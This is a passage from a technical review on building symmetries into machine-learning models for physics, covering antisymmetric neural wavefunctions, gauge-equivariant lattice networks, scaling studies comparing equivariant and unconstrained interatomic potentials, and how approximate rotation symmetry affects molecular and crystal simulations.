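Researchers can train a network to represent ψ without any reference data. In variational Monte Carlo, they estimate the average energy of the network's wavefunction by random sampling and adjust the weights to lower it. This works because no wavefunction has an average energy below that of the true ground state, the system's lowest-energy state. For fermions, however, this is true only among antisymmetric wavefunctions. Kessler, Calcavecchia and Kühne (2019) point out in *Artificial Neural Networks as Trial Wave Functions for Quantum Monte Carlo* that the symmetric ground state has a lower energy than the antisymmetric one.

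Two particles in a one-dimensional trap show the effect. In suitable units (hartrees, of 27.2 eV each), the trap's two lowest levels have energies 0.5 and 1.5. If the particles don't interact, two bosons both occupy the lower level, with a total energy of 1. Two fermions of the same spin must occupy different levels, with a total of 2. Now let a network's wavefunction be a mixture, with a fraction p of its probability in the symmetric state and the rest in the antisymmetric one. Its energy is

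E = 2(1 − p) + 1·p = 2 − p.

Any violation of antisymmetry lowers the energy. At p = 0.01, the energy is 0.27 eV too low, about ten times the thermal energy at room temperature. If training starts exactly at the antisymmetric state, even a tiny disturbance grows until the network learns the boson solution.

The energy gap between fermions and bosons widens with more particles. Ten fermions in this trap have a total energy of 50, while ten bosons have 5. A penalty for violating antisymmetry would have to outweigh this gap. If any violation remained, the computed energy would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound on the true energy, so researchers couldn't assume that the lower of two computed energies was closer to the true one.

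The simplest exact fix is to sum the network's output over all orderings of the particles, with a minus sign for every odd ordering. Kessler and colleagues do this for two particles, but the sum has N! terms, which is 3.6 million for ten particles. A Slater determinant computes a signed sum of this kind with only a few hundred multiplications for ten particles. It is the determinant of a square table containing the values φᵢ(rⱼ) of N single-particle functions. Swapping two particles swaps two columns of the table, which reverses the determinant's sign.

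The determinant alone is a crude wavefunction, so Kessler and colleagues multiply it by a network. When the network was free to treat the two particles differently, the product came within 0.001 hartree of the exact fermion energy. But where the particles repelled each other strongly over a long range, the product lost its symmetry. The network put one particle on the left of the trap and the other on the right, treating them as distinguishable. The energy was still nearly correct because boson and fermion energies almost coincide in this regime, so checking only the energy would not have revealed the failure.

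Kessler and colleagues restored the symmetry by giving the network only x₁² + x₂² and (x₁ − x₂)² as inputs. Both are unchanged when the particles swap, so the network's factor is exactly symmetric and the product exactly antisymmetric. This was also their most accurate fermion model throughout.

Larger neural wavefunctions also build in antisymmetry. FermiNet, one of the best known, guarantees it with determinants, as *A Score-Based Model for Learning Neural Wavefunctions* (2023) notes in borrowing it for fermions. *Explicitly antisymmetrized neural network layers for variational Monte Carlo simulation* (2021) replaced those determinants with an ordinary network summed over orderings, which is also antisymmetric by construction, to find out which part of FermiNet's design limits its accuracy.

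The same exchange symmetry doesn't have to be built in when the correct state is symmetric. The two electrons in a hydrogen molecule have opposite spins in the ground state, so the part of the wavefunction that depends on position is symmetric. Kessler and colleagues trained a plain network with no built-in symmetry on this molecule, and it predicted the correct bond length. Minimizing the energy pushed the network towards the required symmetry. Whether a network can learn a symmetry therefore depends on the training objective as well as the group.

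### A separate transformation at every point

Rotating a molecule takes three angles, whether it is water or a large protein. But in lattice gauge theory, the symmetry group grows with the system. Physicists use this method to compute quantities such as the masses of protons and neutrons. They divide space and time into a grid and place a matrix U on every link between neighbouring points. For the strong nuclear force, these are 3×3 matrices from the group SU(3), each described by eight parameters.

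A gauge transformation picks an independent matrix g at every point. The link from point x to point y changes as

U → gₓ U g_y⁻¹,

and no physical quantity changes. A modest grid of 16 points in each of four directions has 65,536 points, so its gauge group has 524,288 parameters.

The quantities that stay unchanged are traces of products of links around closed loops, called Wilson loops. Each g cancels against the g⁻¹ of the next link, and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) cancels the remaining pair at the starting point. The smallest loop is a square of four links.

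The simplest version of the theory replaces the matrices with the numbers +1 and −1, so the copies can be counted exactly. A flat 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around has 2⁶³, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, gauge transformations. As with exchange, this number is misleading on its own, because the ratio r/r_inv of Tahmasebi and colleagues is only about 170,000 on this grid for functions that multiply at most four links. The ratio rises to about 11 million on a 16 × 16 grid, whereas the corresponding number for rotations doesn't depend on the size of the molecule.

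A convolutional network can avoid some of this growth by looking at one small patch of the grid at a time. A single square has only eight gauge copies, few enough for a network to memorize, but a loop four links wide and four high passes through 16 links and has 32,768. Multiplying only some of the links also doesn't reduce the network's error, because the product of any 15 is uncorrelated with the product of all 16 when averaged over gauge copies. This is the same problem as the pseudoscalar test, with 16 factors instead of three.

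For this reason, Favoni, Ipp, Müller and Schuh built the symmetry into a convolutional network in 2022. Their layers carry loops from one grid point to the next by multiplying with the link between the points, so everything stored at a point changes only by the g of that point. Each layer can then multiply loops stored at the same point to make longer ones. The network learned gauge-invariant quantities that ordinary convolutional networks failed to find. Its extra operations are products of small matrices, so exact symmetry here, unlike with rotation, doesn't require computationally heavy, high-order tensor products.

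## Does built-in symmetry still pay as data and computing grow?

A constrained model doesn't need training examples to learn rotational symmetry. Most researchers accept that this helps when data are scarce, but they disagree about whether it still matters with a hundred million training structures and thousands of GPU-hours. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. By that argument, a large enough network will learn the symmetry anyway, and the constraint will only slow it down.

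A network's error usually falls as a power of the data or computing it receives:

error = F / C^γ.

C is the budget, F is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. If built-in symmetry only lowers F, the constrained model keeps the same percentage lead at every budget, and faster software for the unconstrained model could cancel that lead. If built-in symmetry raises γ, the lead grows with the budget.

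### What the theory predicts

Elesedy and Zaidi proved an exact formula for a simple case in 2021. Suppose a linear function has r weights, of which only r_inv remain free once the function has to be invariant. Fit all r weights by least squares to n examples with normally distributed inputs and noise of variance σ², then average the fitted function over the group. For n > r + 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error by

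σ²(r − r_inv)/(n − r − 1).

This is the A² of the earlier sections, the part of the error that comes from broken symmetry, averaged over inputs. For example, if the correct answer is a multiple of the sum of 100 inputs, their order doesn't matter and only one weight is free. The gain from averaging is 0.11σ² with 1,000 examples and 0.001σ² with 100,000. This gain shrinks as data grow, but so does the rest of the excess error, and the unaveraged fit's excess error is 100 times the averaged fit's at every n. In this case symmetry changes F but not the exponent.

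Tahmasebi and Jegelka extended the theory to smooth functions in 2023. They studied kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, and showed that the squared error shrinks in proportion to

(σ²V/n)^(2s/(2s+d)).

Here s measures how smooth the function is, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after every orbit has shrunk to a single point. A finite group with |G| elements typically divides V by |G|, which is equivalent to having |G| times as much data. A continuous group such as the rotations also lowers d, which raises the exponent.

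For molecules, building in rotation symmetry raises the predicted exponent very little. The molecules in the largest scaling study of interatomic potentials, by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, have 27 atoms on average, and so 81 coordinates. Translation symmetry reduces these to 78 dimensions, and rotation symmetry reduces them to 75. The error of their unconstrained network fell as the 0.31 power of the amount of data. With s chosen to give 0.31 for 78 dimensions, the formula gives 0.315 for 75, whereas their best constrained network reached an exponent of 0.75.

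The formula assumes noisy labels, but DFT calculations have almost no noise. The usual noise-free rate, n^(−s/d), gives a similar answer, with the exponent rising from 0.31 to 0.32. So if built-in rotational symmetry does raise the exponent a lot, it must do so for some reason other than the three coordinates it removes. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same point and call for a new theory.

### Measuring how much data a symmetry saves

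The theory predicts that building in a symmetry group with 12 elements should cut the data requirement by a factor of 12. Adly tested this on the petal task, in which a point's correct label repeats n times around a ring. The networks had 1,185 weights and trained on 50 to 6,400 points. Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. At n = 12, the network that averaged its output over all 12 rotations needed 400 points, while a plain network needed 6,400, or 16 times as many.

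The saving should double whenever n doubles, which corresponds to a slope of 1 on a log-log plot. Adly estimated a slope of 1.28 across seven values of n, but the estimate is fragile. Resampling the runs and the values of n gave an interval from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. A repeat with more closely spaced training-set sizes gave a slope of −0.82 with an even wider interval. In another repeat, the averaged network needed 1,600 training points at n = 12 instead of 400, and the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.14 when Adly raised the accuracy target from 70% to 85%.

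A control experiment gave a clearer result. Adly averaged another network over the same number of rotations but used the wrong angles. Its slope was −0.77, which differed from the correctly averaged network's slope by 1.97 (interval 0.79 to 3.26). Averaging therefore saves data only if it uses the task's actual symmetry. The interval for the wrong-angle slope includes zero, so it is unclear whether a wrong symmetry is worse than none.

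Adly's network needs less data to reach the target, but it runs once for each of the n rotations, so the total computing needed stays about the same. In molecular modelling, where public datasets now hold a hundred million structures, computing is often a tighter limit than data.

### Rigid bodies

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of saving on a task where a simulator can produce unlimited data. Three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, and the network receives their surfaces at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. If the whole scene rotates, including the direction of gravity, the correct answer rotates with it.

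One study compared a standard Transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr). GATr's features include blocks of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions and rotations, and its layers treat these blocks equivariantly. It otherwise closely follows the standard Transformer's design, so this comparison isolates the effect of symmetry better than most.

To measure how much data built-in symmetry saves, Brehmer and colleagues gave every run the same budget of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and varied the number of distinct examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the standard Transformer was much less accurate than GATr, but it caught up when it trained on randomly transformed copies for thousands of epochs. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and GATr was still ahead.

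To measure the saving in computing, they made data effectively unlimited and varied the budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. GATr's loss was about half the standard Transformer's at every budget. The fitted curves were

standard Transformer: 1.03/C^0.268

GATr: 0.14/C^0.236.

The two exponents agree within their uncertainties, as the theory predicts. On the central estimates, GATr's lead shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. However, the uncertainty in the exponents is too large to tell whether the curves would cross at all.

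With an exponent of 0.268, the standard Transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to close a twofold gap in loss. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. They report that two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and that their GATr code used the hardware less efficiently. Most of the 13-fold advantage could therefore disappear when measured in hours.

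### Four architectures and 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (ICLR 2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to built-in symmetry. They trained every network to predict energies and direct forces for 34 million electrically neutral molecules from Open Molecules 2025, a public collection of DFT calculations. They made one pass through the data with each network, as is customary in scaling studies of language models.

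They compared an unconstrained message-passing network with three constrained ones, EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN. They tuned the training settings for all but eSEN on models with about a million weights. Because eSEN takes more computing to train, they used settings from earlier work for it. They then widened each network until it filled a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, kept the lowest loss at each budget and fitted the power law.

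Halving an error that falls as C^(−γ) takes 2^(1/γ) times as much computing. The last column below comes from the fitted curves.

| Network | Rotation built in? | Exponent γ | Extra computing to halve the error | Loss at 10¹⁷ operations (unconstrained = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | no | 0.142 | 130 times | 1 |
| EGNN | yes, with vectors | 0.173 | 55 times | 0.72 |
| GemNet-OC | yes, with distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times | 0.31 |
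| eSEN | yes, with higher orders | 0.403 | 5.6 times | 0.23 |

The ranking was the same when they measured training time in GPU-hours, even though tensor products run less efficiently on GPUs. The exponents for data alone rose in the same order, from 0.31 to 0.39, 0.50 and 0.75, and those for the number of weights rose from 0.28 to 0.82. If these trends continue, the lead of the constrained models grows without limit, which contradicts both the bitter lesson and the simple theory.

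But the table is weak evidence that exact symmetry raises the exponent. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all exactly symmetric, but their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The first two rows, which compare no rotation symmetry with exact symmetry, differ by only 0.031. The gain from raising eSEN's maximum angular order can't come from exact symmetry, since both versions have it.

An experiment with test-time averaging supports this. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averaged the unconstrained network's predictions over rotated copies of each molecule, which removes much of the error due to broken symmetry. The loss dropped by a constant factor, the benefit levelled off after a few copies and the exponent stayed the same. So the unconstrained network's main limit at scale is how well it has learned the chemistry, which determines the error that remains after averaging.

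The three constrained networks also differ in how much angular detail a layer can compute, and the unconstrained network has to learn every product of directions. Domina and colleagues found the same weakness in PET when its target had a high angular order. The steeper slopes therefore most likely come from the better angular features built into the constrained models. Exact symmetry also contributes, but probably less.

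Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested whether training on each molecule only once puts the unconstrained network at a disadvantage. They kept 1% of the molecules and trained for 100 epochs. Without augmentation, the network overfitted and its loss stopped following the power law. With augmentation, the exponent returned to about 0.14, the same as in a single pass through the full dataset. Repeated molecules were then as useful as new ones, as Brehmer and colleagues also found. But the exponent of eSEN, the constrained network, didn't change either, so the gap continued to widen.

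### Does a symmetry loss improve the slope?

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh then tried to strengthen the unconstrained network's learned symmetry with the symmetry loss described earlier. They used five extra rotated copies of each molecule, so each training step took six times as much computing.

The data exponent rose slightly, the exponent for the number of weights fell, and the exponent for computing didn't change. For a fixed amount of computing, the loss is therefore 6^0.142 times as high, or about 29% higher. Using the same computing on new molecules is better, since these are also randomly oriented.

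Ngo and Ravanbakhsh interpret the smaller exponent for weights to mean that adding weights now lowers the loss more effectively, and that the symmetry loss benefits larger models more. Their own formula implies the opposite. They write the loss as

A/N^α + B/D^β,

with N weights and D atoms of training data. When data are plentiful, only the first term matters, and a smaller α makes it fall more slowly as N grows. With α = 0.28, the network needs about 12 times as many weights to halve this term. If α fell to 0.2, to take an illustrative value, it would need 32 times as many. The symmetry loss could still help at the sizes they tested if it also lowers A, but that help would shrink as the network grows.

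The experiment covered only one kind of symmetry loss. Elhag and colleagues tested TransIP's loss on hidden features and found larger gains early in training, but nobody has measured its scaling exponent.

### Geometric hints at 4 million and 102 million structures

AllScAIP, the potential that Qu and colleagues published in March 2026, supports the bitter lesson more than Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results do. It starts with almost none of the rotation symmetry. Qu and colleagues rotated molecules and compared the forces an untrained model predicted for them with its original predictions, rotated the same way. The average cosine similarity was 0.68, where 1 means a perfect match. After training on 102 million structures, it was 0.9999, the same as for UMA, a constrained model. For a single force, a cosine similarity of 0.9999 allows an error of about 0.8 degrees in direction, so this test can't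 rule out a very small symmetry error.

Qu and colleagues tested two optional additions to the attention scores. An angular encoding based on spherical harmonics supplies the angles between bonds, and a distance encoding supplies the distances between atoms. They trained networks with and without both encodings, for 80 epochs on 4 million structures from Open Molecules and for 10 epochs on the full 102 million.

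| Training structures | Weights | Force error with encodings (meV/Å) | Force error without (meV/Å) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 35 million | 9.35 | 10.21 | 9% |
| 4 million | 85 million | 6.88 | 7.55 | 10% |
| 102 million | 35 million | 6.61 | 7.22 | 9% |
| 102 million | 85 million | 5.10 | 5.23 | 3% |

With the larger network and dataset, the energy error was even slightly lower without the encodings (0.64 meV per atom) than with them (0.67). Qu and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritize scale over built-in knowledge.

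The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the encodings' benefit for forces shrank only when the network and the dataset were both large. More data alone did not make the encodings redundant, because they gave the smaller network a 9% improvement at both dataset sizes. Some of the change could come from longer training, since 10 epochs on 102 million structures amount to about three times as many training examples as 80 epochs on 4 million.

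Speed is a stronger argument against the encodings. On a system of 1,000 atoms, the 85-million-weight network simulated 4.0 nanoseconds per day without them and 1.1 with them. The smaller network simulated 2.3 with them. The larger network without encodings was faster than the smaller network with them, and its force error was about 20% lower on both datasets. Even with 4 million structures, a user who cares about simulation speed would do better to use a larger network than to add the encodings.

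But this experiment doesn't test exact rotation symmetry. AllScAIP has to learn rotation symmetry with or without the encodings, which only make angles and distances easier for it to use. Qu and colleagues also kept the constraints they thought would be hard for a network to learn, such as conservative forces, and applied the bitter lesson only to the rest of the physics.

The medium version of eSEN, a constrained model, had a lower force error than the unconstrained AllScAIP with encodings, by 1% on 4 million structures and by 7% on 102 million. AllScAIP had a lower energy error, by 12% on the smaller dataset and 20% on the larger. A bug in the shared software inflated the per-atom energy errors of all these models, so the force errors are more reliable. They give no evidence that an unconstrained model overtakes a constrained one as data grow.

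### PET on the leaderboards

The best evidence that unconstrained models can compete at large scale comes from PET. Bigi and colleagues trained PET-OAM, a version with 730 million weights, on three collections of crystal structures. The largest, OMat24, has more than 110 million. They tested the model on Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark in which a model relaxes about 257,000 candidate crystals and predicts which are stable. The F1 score in the table combines the precision and recall of those predictions.

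Liao and colleagues compared the leading models in April 2026, including their own EquiformerV3. A higher combined score or F1 score is better, as is a lower error in thermal conductivity.

| Model | Rotation built in? | Combined score | F1 | Conductivity error | Training (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3 | yes | 0.902 | 0.931 | 0.118 | 5,700 |
| PET-OAM | no | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.119 | 20,500 |
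| UMA-M-1.1 | yes | 0.889 | 0.929 | 0.176 | over 129,000 |
| eSEN | yes | 0.888 | 0.925 | 0.170 | not given |
| ORB v3 | no | 0.860 | 0.905 | 0.210 | not given |

PET-OAM ranks second, close behind EquiformerV3 and ahead of two other constrained models. Its scores here include the rotation averaging described earlier. PET-OAM took 3.6 times as many GPU-hours to train as EquiformerV3, partly because it made 15 passes through OMat24 instead of 6. But UMA, a constrained model that also covers other kinds of chemistry, took at least six times as many GPU-hours as PET-OAM. Training time varies more among the constrained models than between PET-OAM and EquiformerV3, the best of them.

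Models that nearly tie on this leaderboard may still scale differently. When Liao and colleagues raised EquiformerV3's maximum angular order from 4 to 6, its force error on held-out OMat24 structures fell from 43.5 to 41.6 meV/Å, but its benchmark scores hardly changed. They suspect that the training data, not the network, now limit the scores. If so, models with different scaling exponents could all level off at about the same score.

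Bigi and colleagues also trained a PET model with 190 million weights on SPICE, a dataset of small organic molecules, peptides and water. It had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of the test set, for example 0.09 against 0.15 meV per atom on molecules from the PubChem database. Its force errors were lower on five parts, but eSEN had lower force errors on the two with liquid-like surroundings, water (2.50 against 3.05 meV/Å) and amino acids in water (3.68 against 4.37).

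PET trained for three times as many epochs as eSEN in this comparison, but Bigi and colleagues estimate from the models' speeds that the total computing was about the same. They measured speed on systems of several sizes and found that PET combined speed and accuracy very well, though they warn that better software could shift the balance either way. On the SPICE evidence, an unconstrained model can match or beat a strong constrained one at a similar training budget, but the comparison covers only one budget and a fairly small dataset.

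### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh wanted to scale up ordinary Transformers but found them unstable, so they used simple message passing, in which each message depends on only two atoms. The accuracy of that network got worse as they added layers. PET and AllScAIP are Transformers in which the bonds around an atom exchange information through attention. One layer can therefore combine the directions of several neighbours before summing over them, which simple message passing can't do. The network with the low exponent of 0.142 lacks both this ability and exact symmetry, and PET may well have a higher exponent.

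PET-OAM also has far more weights than EquiformerV3, 730 million against roughly 30 million, but these counts are a misleading measure of the computing each model needs. Bigi and colleagues made PET's per-atom features four times as wide as its per-bond features. A crystal has 30 to 50 times as many bonds as atoms, so this adds a huge number of weights but almost no computing.

The number of epochs explains less than it first appears to. An unconstrained model tends to need more epochs, as PET did. But Shen and colleagues found that networks learn rough rotation symmetry within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, and one epoch of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's data takes about 66,000 steps even at their largest batch size, 512 molecules. Their 100-epoch test also left the exponents unchanged. If PET benefits from extra epochs, it probably uses most of them to learn chemistry that constrained models learn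 more easily from their angular features.

Pretraining favours unconstrained models because they have to learn the symmetry only once. Bigi and colleagues took a model pretrained on OMat24 and fine-tuned it on MAD, a dataset more than 1,000 times smaller. Fine-tuning took 30 epochs, while training from scratch took 700 or more and left errors about twice as large. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not study pretraining, including the denoising method used for the Orb models, in which a network first learns to remove random displacements from atoms. The strongest constrained models now use such methods too. Liao and colleagues added a denoising task to EquiformerV3's training.

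The experiments also differ in what they changed. Brehmer and colleagues removed exact symmetry, kept almost everything else, and found that the model with exact symmetry had a constant lead. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh changed whole architectures and found different slopes. Qu and colleagues removed optional angle and distance features from a model that was never exactly symmetric, and the benefit of those features faded only at the largest scale they tested. These results suggest that exact rotation symmetry lowers the error by a roughly constant factor, while good angular features can change the slope. A Transformer may be able to learn such features from enough data.

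### What a fair comparison would look like

Isolating the effect of exact symmetry would require two networks that differ in nothing else. One way is to start with an edge-aligned network such as eSEN and replace the two learned weights for each pair of orders in its restricted layers with four independent ones. This would break the symmetry but leave the angular features and the amount of computing almost unchanged. If the exponent stayed near 0.4, exact symmetry would not be the cause of eSEN's steep slope. Another way is to compare an unconstrained network with the same network inside an exact wrapper, such as a frame with four runs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left wrappers of this kind to future work.

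Both networks would have to train on the same structures and compute forces the same way. Each would need its own tuned learning rate, size and number of epochs, because shared settings would handicap at least one of them. Brehmer and colleagues found that most of any additional computing should go into longer training for the standard Transformer and into a larger model for GATr.

The budget should be measured in GPU-hours on the same hardware, with similarly optimized code, and should include pretraining. It would have to vary by at least a factor of 100. If the exponents are 0.142 and 0.173, the ratio between the two errors changes by only 15% over that range, while with exponents of 0.142 and 0.403 it changes by a factor of 3.3. A comparison at a single budget, like a leaderboard entry, can't show whether a lead is constant or growing.

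A potential that runs for millions of simulation steps may use far more computing after training than during it. EquiformerV3 took fewer GPU-hours to train than PET-OAM, but in the silicon test by Liu and colleagues it ran about eight times slower than the unconstrained ORB v3. Comparisons for people who run simulations should therefore plot error against simulation speed as well as training time.

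## What goes wrong in simulations when rotation symmetry is only approximate?

A benchmark score averages a model's errors over many structures, but in molecular dynamics the errors feed back into the simulation. The program computes the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance and computes the next forces from the new positions. With steps of 0.5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond), simulating one nanosecond takes two million steps. Errors that vary randomly from step to step largely cancel. The symmetry error of an unconstrained model may not, because it isn't random: the same structure in the same orientation always produces the same error.

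### What a preferred direction does to the motion

In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a system's energy comes with a conserved quantity. Momentum is conserved when the energy is symmetric under shifts in position, and angular momentum, which measures how strongly a body spins and about which axis, is conserved when it is symmetric under rotations.

The rotation case takes only a few lines. The angular momentum L of an isolated molecule changes at a rate equal to the total torque:

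dL/dt = Σ rᵢ × Fᵢ.

The component of this torque along any axis is −dE/dα, where α is the angle through which the whole molecule has turned about that axis. If the energy doesn't depend on orientation, dE/dα is zero and the angular momentum L never changes. In an unconstrained model the energy depends slightly on α, so L can change even without an external torque.

These errors are bounded in the two-atom model from the first section, whose energy is E₀ + ε cos²θ with ε = 10 meV. If the total energy is constant, the false torque can add at most 10 meV to the bond's rotational energy, however long the simulation runs, because the model's energy varies by only 10 meV over all directions. If the bond exchanges heat with surroundings at room temperature, it points in the vertical direction exp(−10/25.9) = 0.68 times as often as in any given horizontal direction. This bias stays the same size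 in longer simulations.

The limit exists only because the forces are the slope of an energy. Suppose a bond can turn in a plane, and a direct-force model pushes it anticlockwise with a torque of 1 meV per radian at every angle. Because the torque doesn't depend on orientation, the forces are exactly equivariant under rotations in the plane. But each full turn adds 2π ≈ 6.3 meV of energy, and a thousand turns add 6.3 eV. A small break in energy conservation can therefore keep heating a simulation, rather than just biasing it as a small break in rotation symmetry does.

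### Water, alone and in bulk

Langer and colleagues ran the first careful test of these effects. They trained a conservative version of PET on 1,593 configurations of bulk water, randomly reorienting every structure in each epoch. They then compared simulations using the plain model with simulations using the same model averaged over 36 orientations. Both use the same trained model, so any difference between them comes from broken symmetry.

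The first test was a single water molecule in empty space, a hard case because the model had been trained only on liquid water. The simulation ran stably for several nanoseconds and conserved energy but not angular momentum, L. The false torque was almost perpendicular to L, so L kept nearly the same length while its direction slowly turned, like the axis of a tilted spinning top. Averaging greatly slowed this turning.

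Few applications depend on the exact rotation of an isolated molecule, though some studies of chemical reactions in gases do. Most simulations sample configurations at a fixed temperature, where a broken symmetry would show up as a preferred orientation. For the single molecule at 300 K, Langer and colleagues found a preference of a fraction of the thermal energy. In liquid water, with 512 molecules simulated for a nanosecond, the orientations were almost uniformly distributed, without any averaging.

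They also measured the symmetry error directly, as the average difference between the plain model and a model averaged over 150 orientations:

| Structures | Difference in total energy (meV) | Difference in forces (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 64 molecules each | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Liquid at 300 K, 512 molecules | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Single molecule at 300 K | 2.7 | 12.0 |

The model's average force error against DFT was 17 meV/Å, more than ten times the symmetry error in the liquid. The symmetry error was ten times larger for the single molecule than in the liquid. The molecule's energy error of 2.7 meV is about a tenth of the thermal energy, which is consistent with the weak preference for some orientations.

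Langer and colleagues checked four properties of the liquid, and none changed by more than the statistical uncertainty. These were the distances between oxygen atoms, the relative orientations of pairs of molecules, and the speeds at which molecules diffuse and reorient.

Ordinary hexagonal ice was a more delicate test because its hydrogens can take many arrangements whose energies differ by only about 0.3 meV per molecule. A false energy difference of that size could change which arrangement comes out lowest. Langer and colleagues relaxed nine such crystals and found that averaging changed their relative energies by about 0.02 meV per molecule and the final positions by about 0.001 Å per atom. This model had not been trained on ice either, but the local surroundings of a molecule in ice are close to those in the liquid.

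Langer and colleagues also tested applying a random rotation before each force calculation, which disturbs energy conservation. By Noether's theorem, energy is conserved when the rule that gives the energy doesn't change with time, but a new random rotation changes that rule at every step. The energy drifted by a few tens of meV per molecule per nanosecond, and a gentle thermostat compensated for this. The average temperatures of the oxygen and hydrogen atoms, measured separately, stayed within 0.2 K of the 300 K target, and the water's structure and diffusion matched those of the averaged model.

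### Crystals that lose their symmetry

A liquid has no preferred orientation, and its constant motion hides a small false force. These errors matter more in crystals, because researchers often want to know a crystal's exact symmetry.

Relaxation finds a crystal's stable form by moving the atoms and changing the shape of the repeating cell until the forces fall below a threshold. Separate software then looks for the rotations, reflections and shifts that carry the crystal onto itself, and counts an operation if every atom lands within some tolerance of an identical atom.

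Bigi and colleagues relaxed 256,963 crystals with PET-OAM, once with conservative forces and once with direct forces, and counted how many kept the symmetry they had started with:

| Forces | Kept at a tolerance of 0.01 Å | Kept at a tolerance of 0.1 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 70% | 88% |
| Direct | 16% | 81% |

With exactly symmetric forces, relaxation can't lower a crystal's symmetry except through rounding errors. With conservative PET, about 77,000 crystals lost symmetry during relaxation at the strict tolerance and about 31,000 at the loose one. With direct forces, 65% of all crystals kept their symmetry at the loose tolerance but not at the strict one, so most of the distortions were real but smaller than 0.1 Å. Averaging the direct forces over rotations and reflections raised the share of crystals that kept their symmetry at the strict tolerance from 16% to 77%.

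These percentages depend on the stopping rule. The relaxations stopped once the forces fell below 0.05 eV/Å, a threshold many times larger than the symmetry errors measured in water. A stricter threshold would give the false forces more steps to act and would probably reduce the share of crystals that kept their symmetry.

Some of the symmetry losses were also correct, as with titanium. At high temperature, titanium is body-centred cubic (BCC), with an atom at each corner of a cube and one in the middle. Thermal motion stabilizes this structure. A relaxation leaves out thermal motion, and without it the stable form is hexagonal close-packed (HCP), so BCC titanium can lower its energy by distorting.

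A constrained model can't leave that hilltop. A quarter-turn about any edge of the cube maps the BCC crystal onto itself, so the stresses along the three edges must be equal. The cube can grow or shrink, but it can't stretch along just one edge. In PET the three stresses differ slightly, so the relaxation moves away from BCC. Bigi and colleagues found that it ended near the close-packed face-centred cubic (FCC) structure. Stretching the BCC cell continuously until one edge is √2 times as long as the other two gives exactly FCC.

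A small calculation shows why the slide is hard to prevent. Let s be the amount of stretch. Near the hilltop the model's energy is −½ks² − δs, where k is the curvature of the hill and δ is the false stress. If each relaxation step moves s downhill by η times the slope, then after n steps

s = (δ/k)[(1 + ηk)ⁿ − 1].

s stays at zero only if δ is exactly zero; otherwise it grows exponentially. With ηk = 0.5, making δ ten times smaller delays this growth by only about six steps. This matches the result of Bigi and colleagues, who found that averaging PET over rotations and reflections made the crystal take longer to leave BCC but did not prevent it from leaving.

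Removing every part of the force that the crystal's known symmetry forbids fixed the problem completely, keeping titanium in the BCC form with both conservative and direct forces. This works only when the researcher knows the symmetry and wants to keep it. Bigi and colleagues consider the spontaneous shift out of BCC harmless and possibly useful, since it leads away from unstable structures. The stable HCP crystal distorted only slightly when relaxed freely.

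### Vibrations

The atoms of a crystal vibrate in collective patterns called phonons, which determine how it stores and conducts heat. To compute them, a program works out how stiffly each atom is held by displacing an atom a small distance, typically 0.03 Å, and calculating how the forces change. It then plots the vibration frequencies along a path through the possible wave patterns, chosen according to the crystal's symmetry.

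For slightly distorted crystals, the choice of path can depend on the tolerance set in the symmetry software. When Bigi and colleagues relaxed HCP titanium with direct forces, the software classed the result as HCP at a tolerance of 0.1 Å and as orthorhombic, a less symmetric class, at 0.01 Å. At 0.001 Å it put all the freely relaxed titanium crystals, including those from conservative forces, in the least symmetric class. A program that chooses the path automatically would then draw quite different plots for almost the same crystal. With conservative forces, the frequencies barely changed, and their overall distribution was practically the same for the distorted and the symmetric crystal. Fixing the path in advance or loosening the tolerance solves the problem.

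A false force can also make the calculated stiffness wrong. At a symmetric minimum the true force on an atom is zero, so a program can save time by displacing the atom in one direction only and dividing the force by the distance. If the model leaves a false force of 1 meV/Å at the minimum, dividing by 0.03 Å produces a false stiffness of 33 meV/Å². Displacing the atom both ways and taking half the difference cancels the false force. Bigi and colleagues report that this change alone can more than halve an unconstrained model's error in thermal conductivity.

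Rotational averaging did not change the conductivity error of conservative PET, which was 0.119 either way. With direct forces, averaging reduced the error only from 0.216 to 0.197, so most of the gap between the two kinds of force does not come from rotational error. Bigi and colleagues found that direct forces gave noticeably different phonons even after they subtracted the net force and made the force-constant matrix symmetric, and they recommend conservative forces for phonon calculations.

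The same pattern appears in elastic properties, which are calculated by relaxing a crystal and slightly changing its shape. On the benchmark LAMBench, conservative PET-OAM predicted resistance to shear with an average error of 8.7 gigapascals, compared with 9.1 for the best constrained model and 23.0 for PET-OAM with direct forces. For resistance to compression, the best constrained model had the lowest error at 7.5, compared with 9.0 for conservative PET-OAM and 23.8 for the direct version. The benchmark's reference calculations use different settings from PET's training data, so small differences mean little, but the gap between conservative and direct forces is large.

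### What a score of zero means

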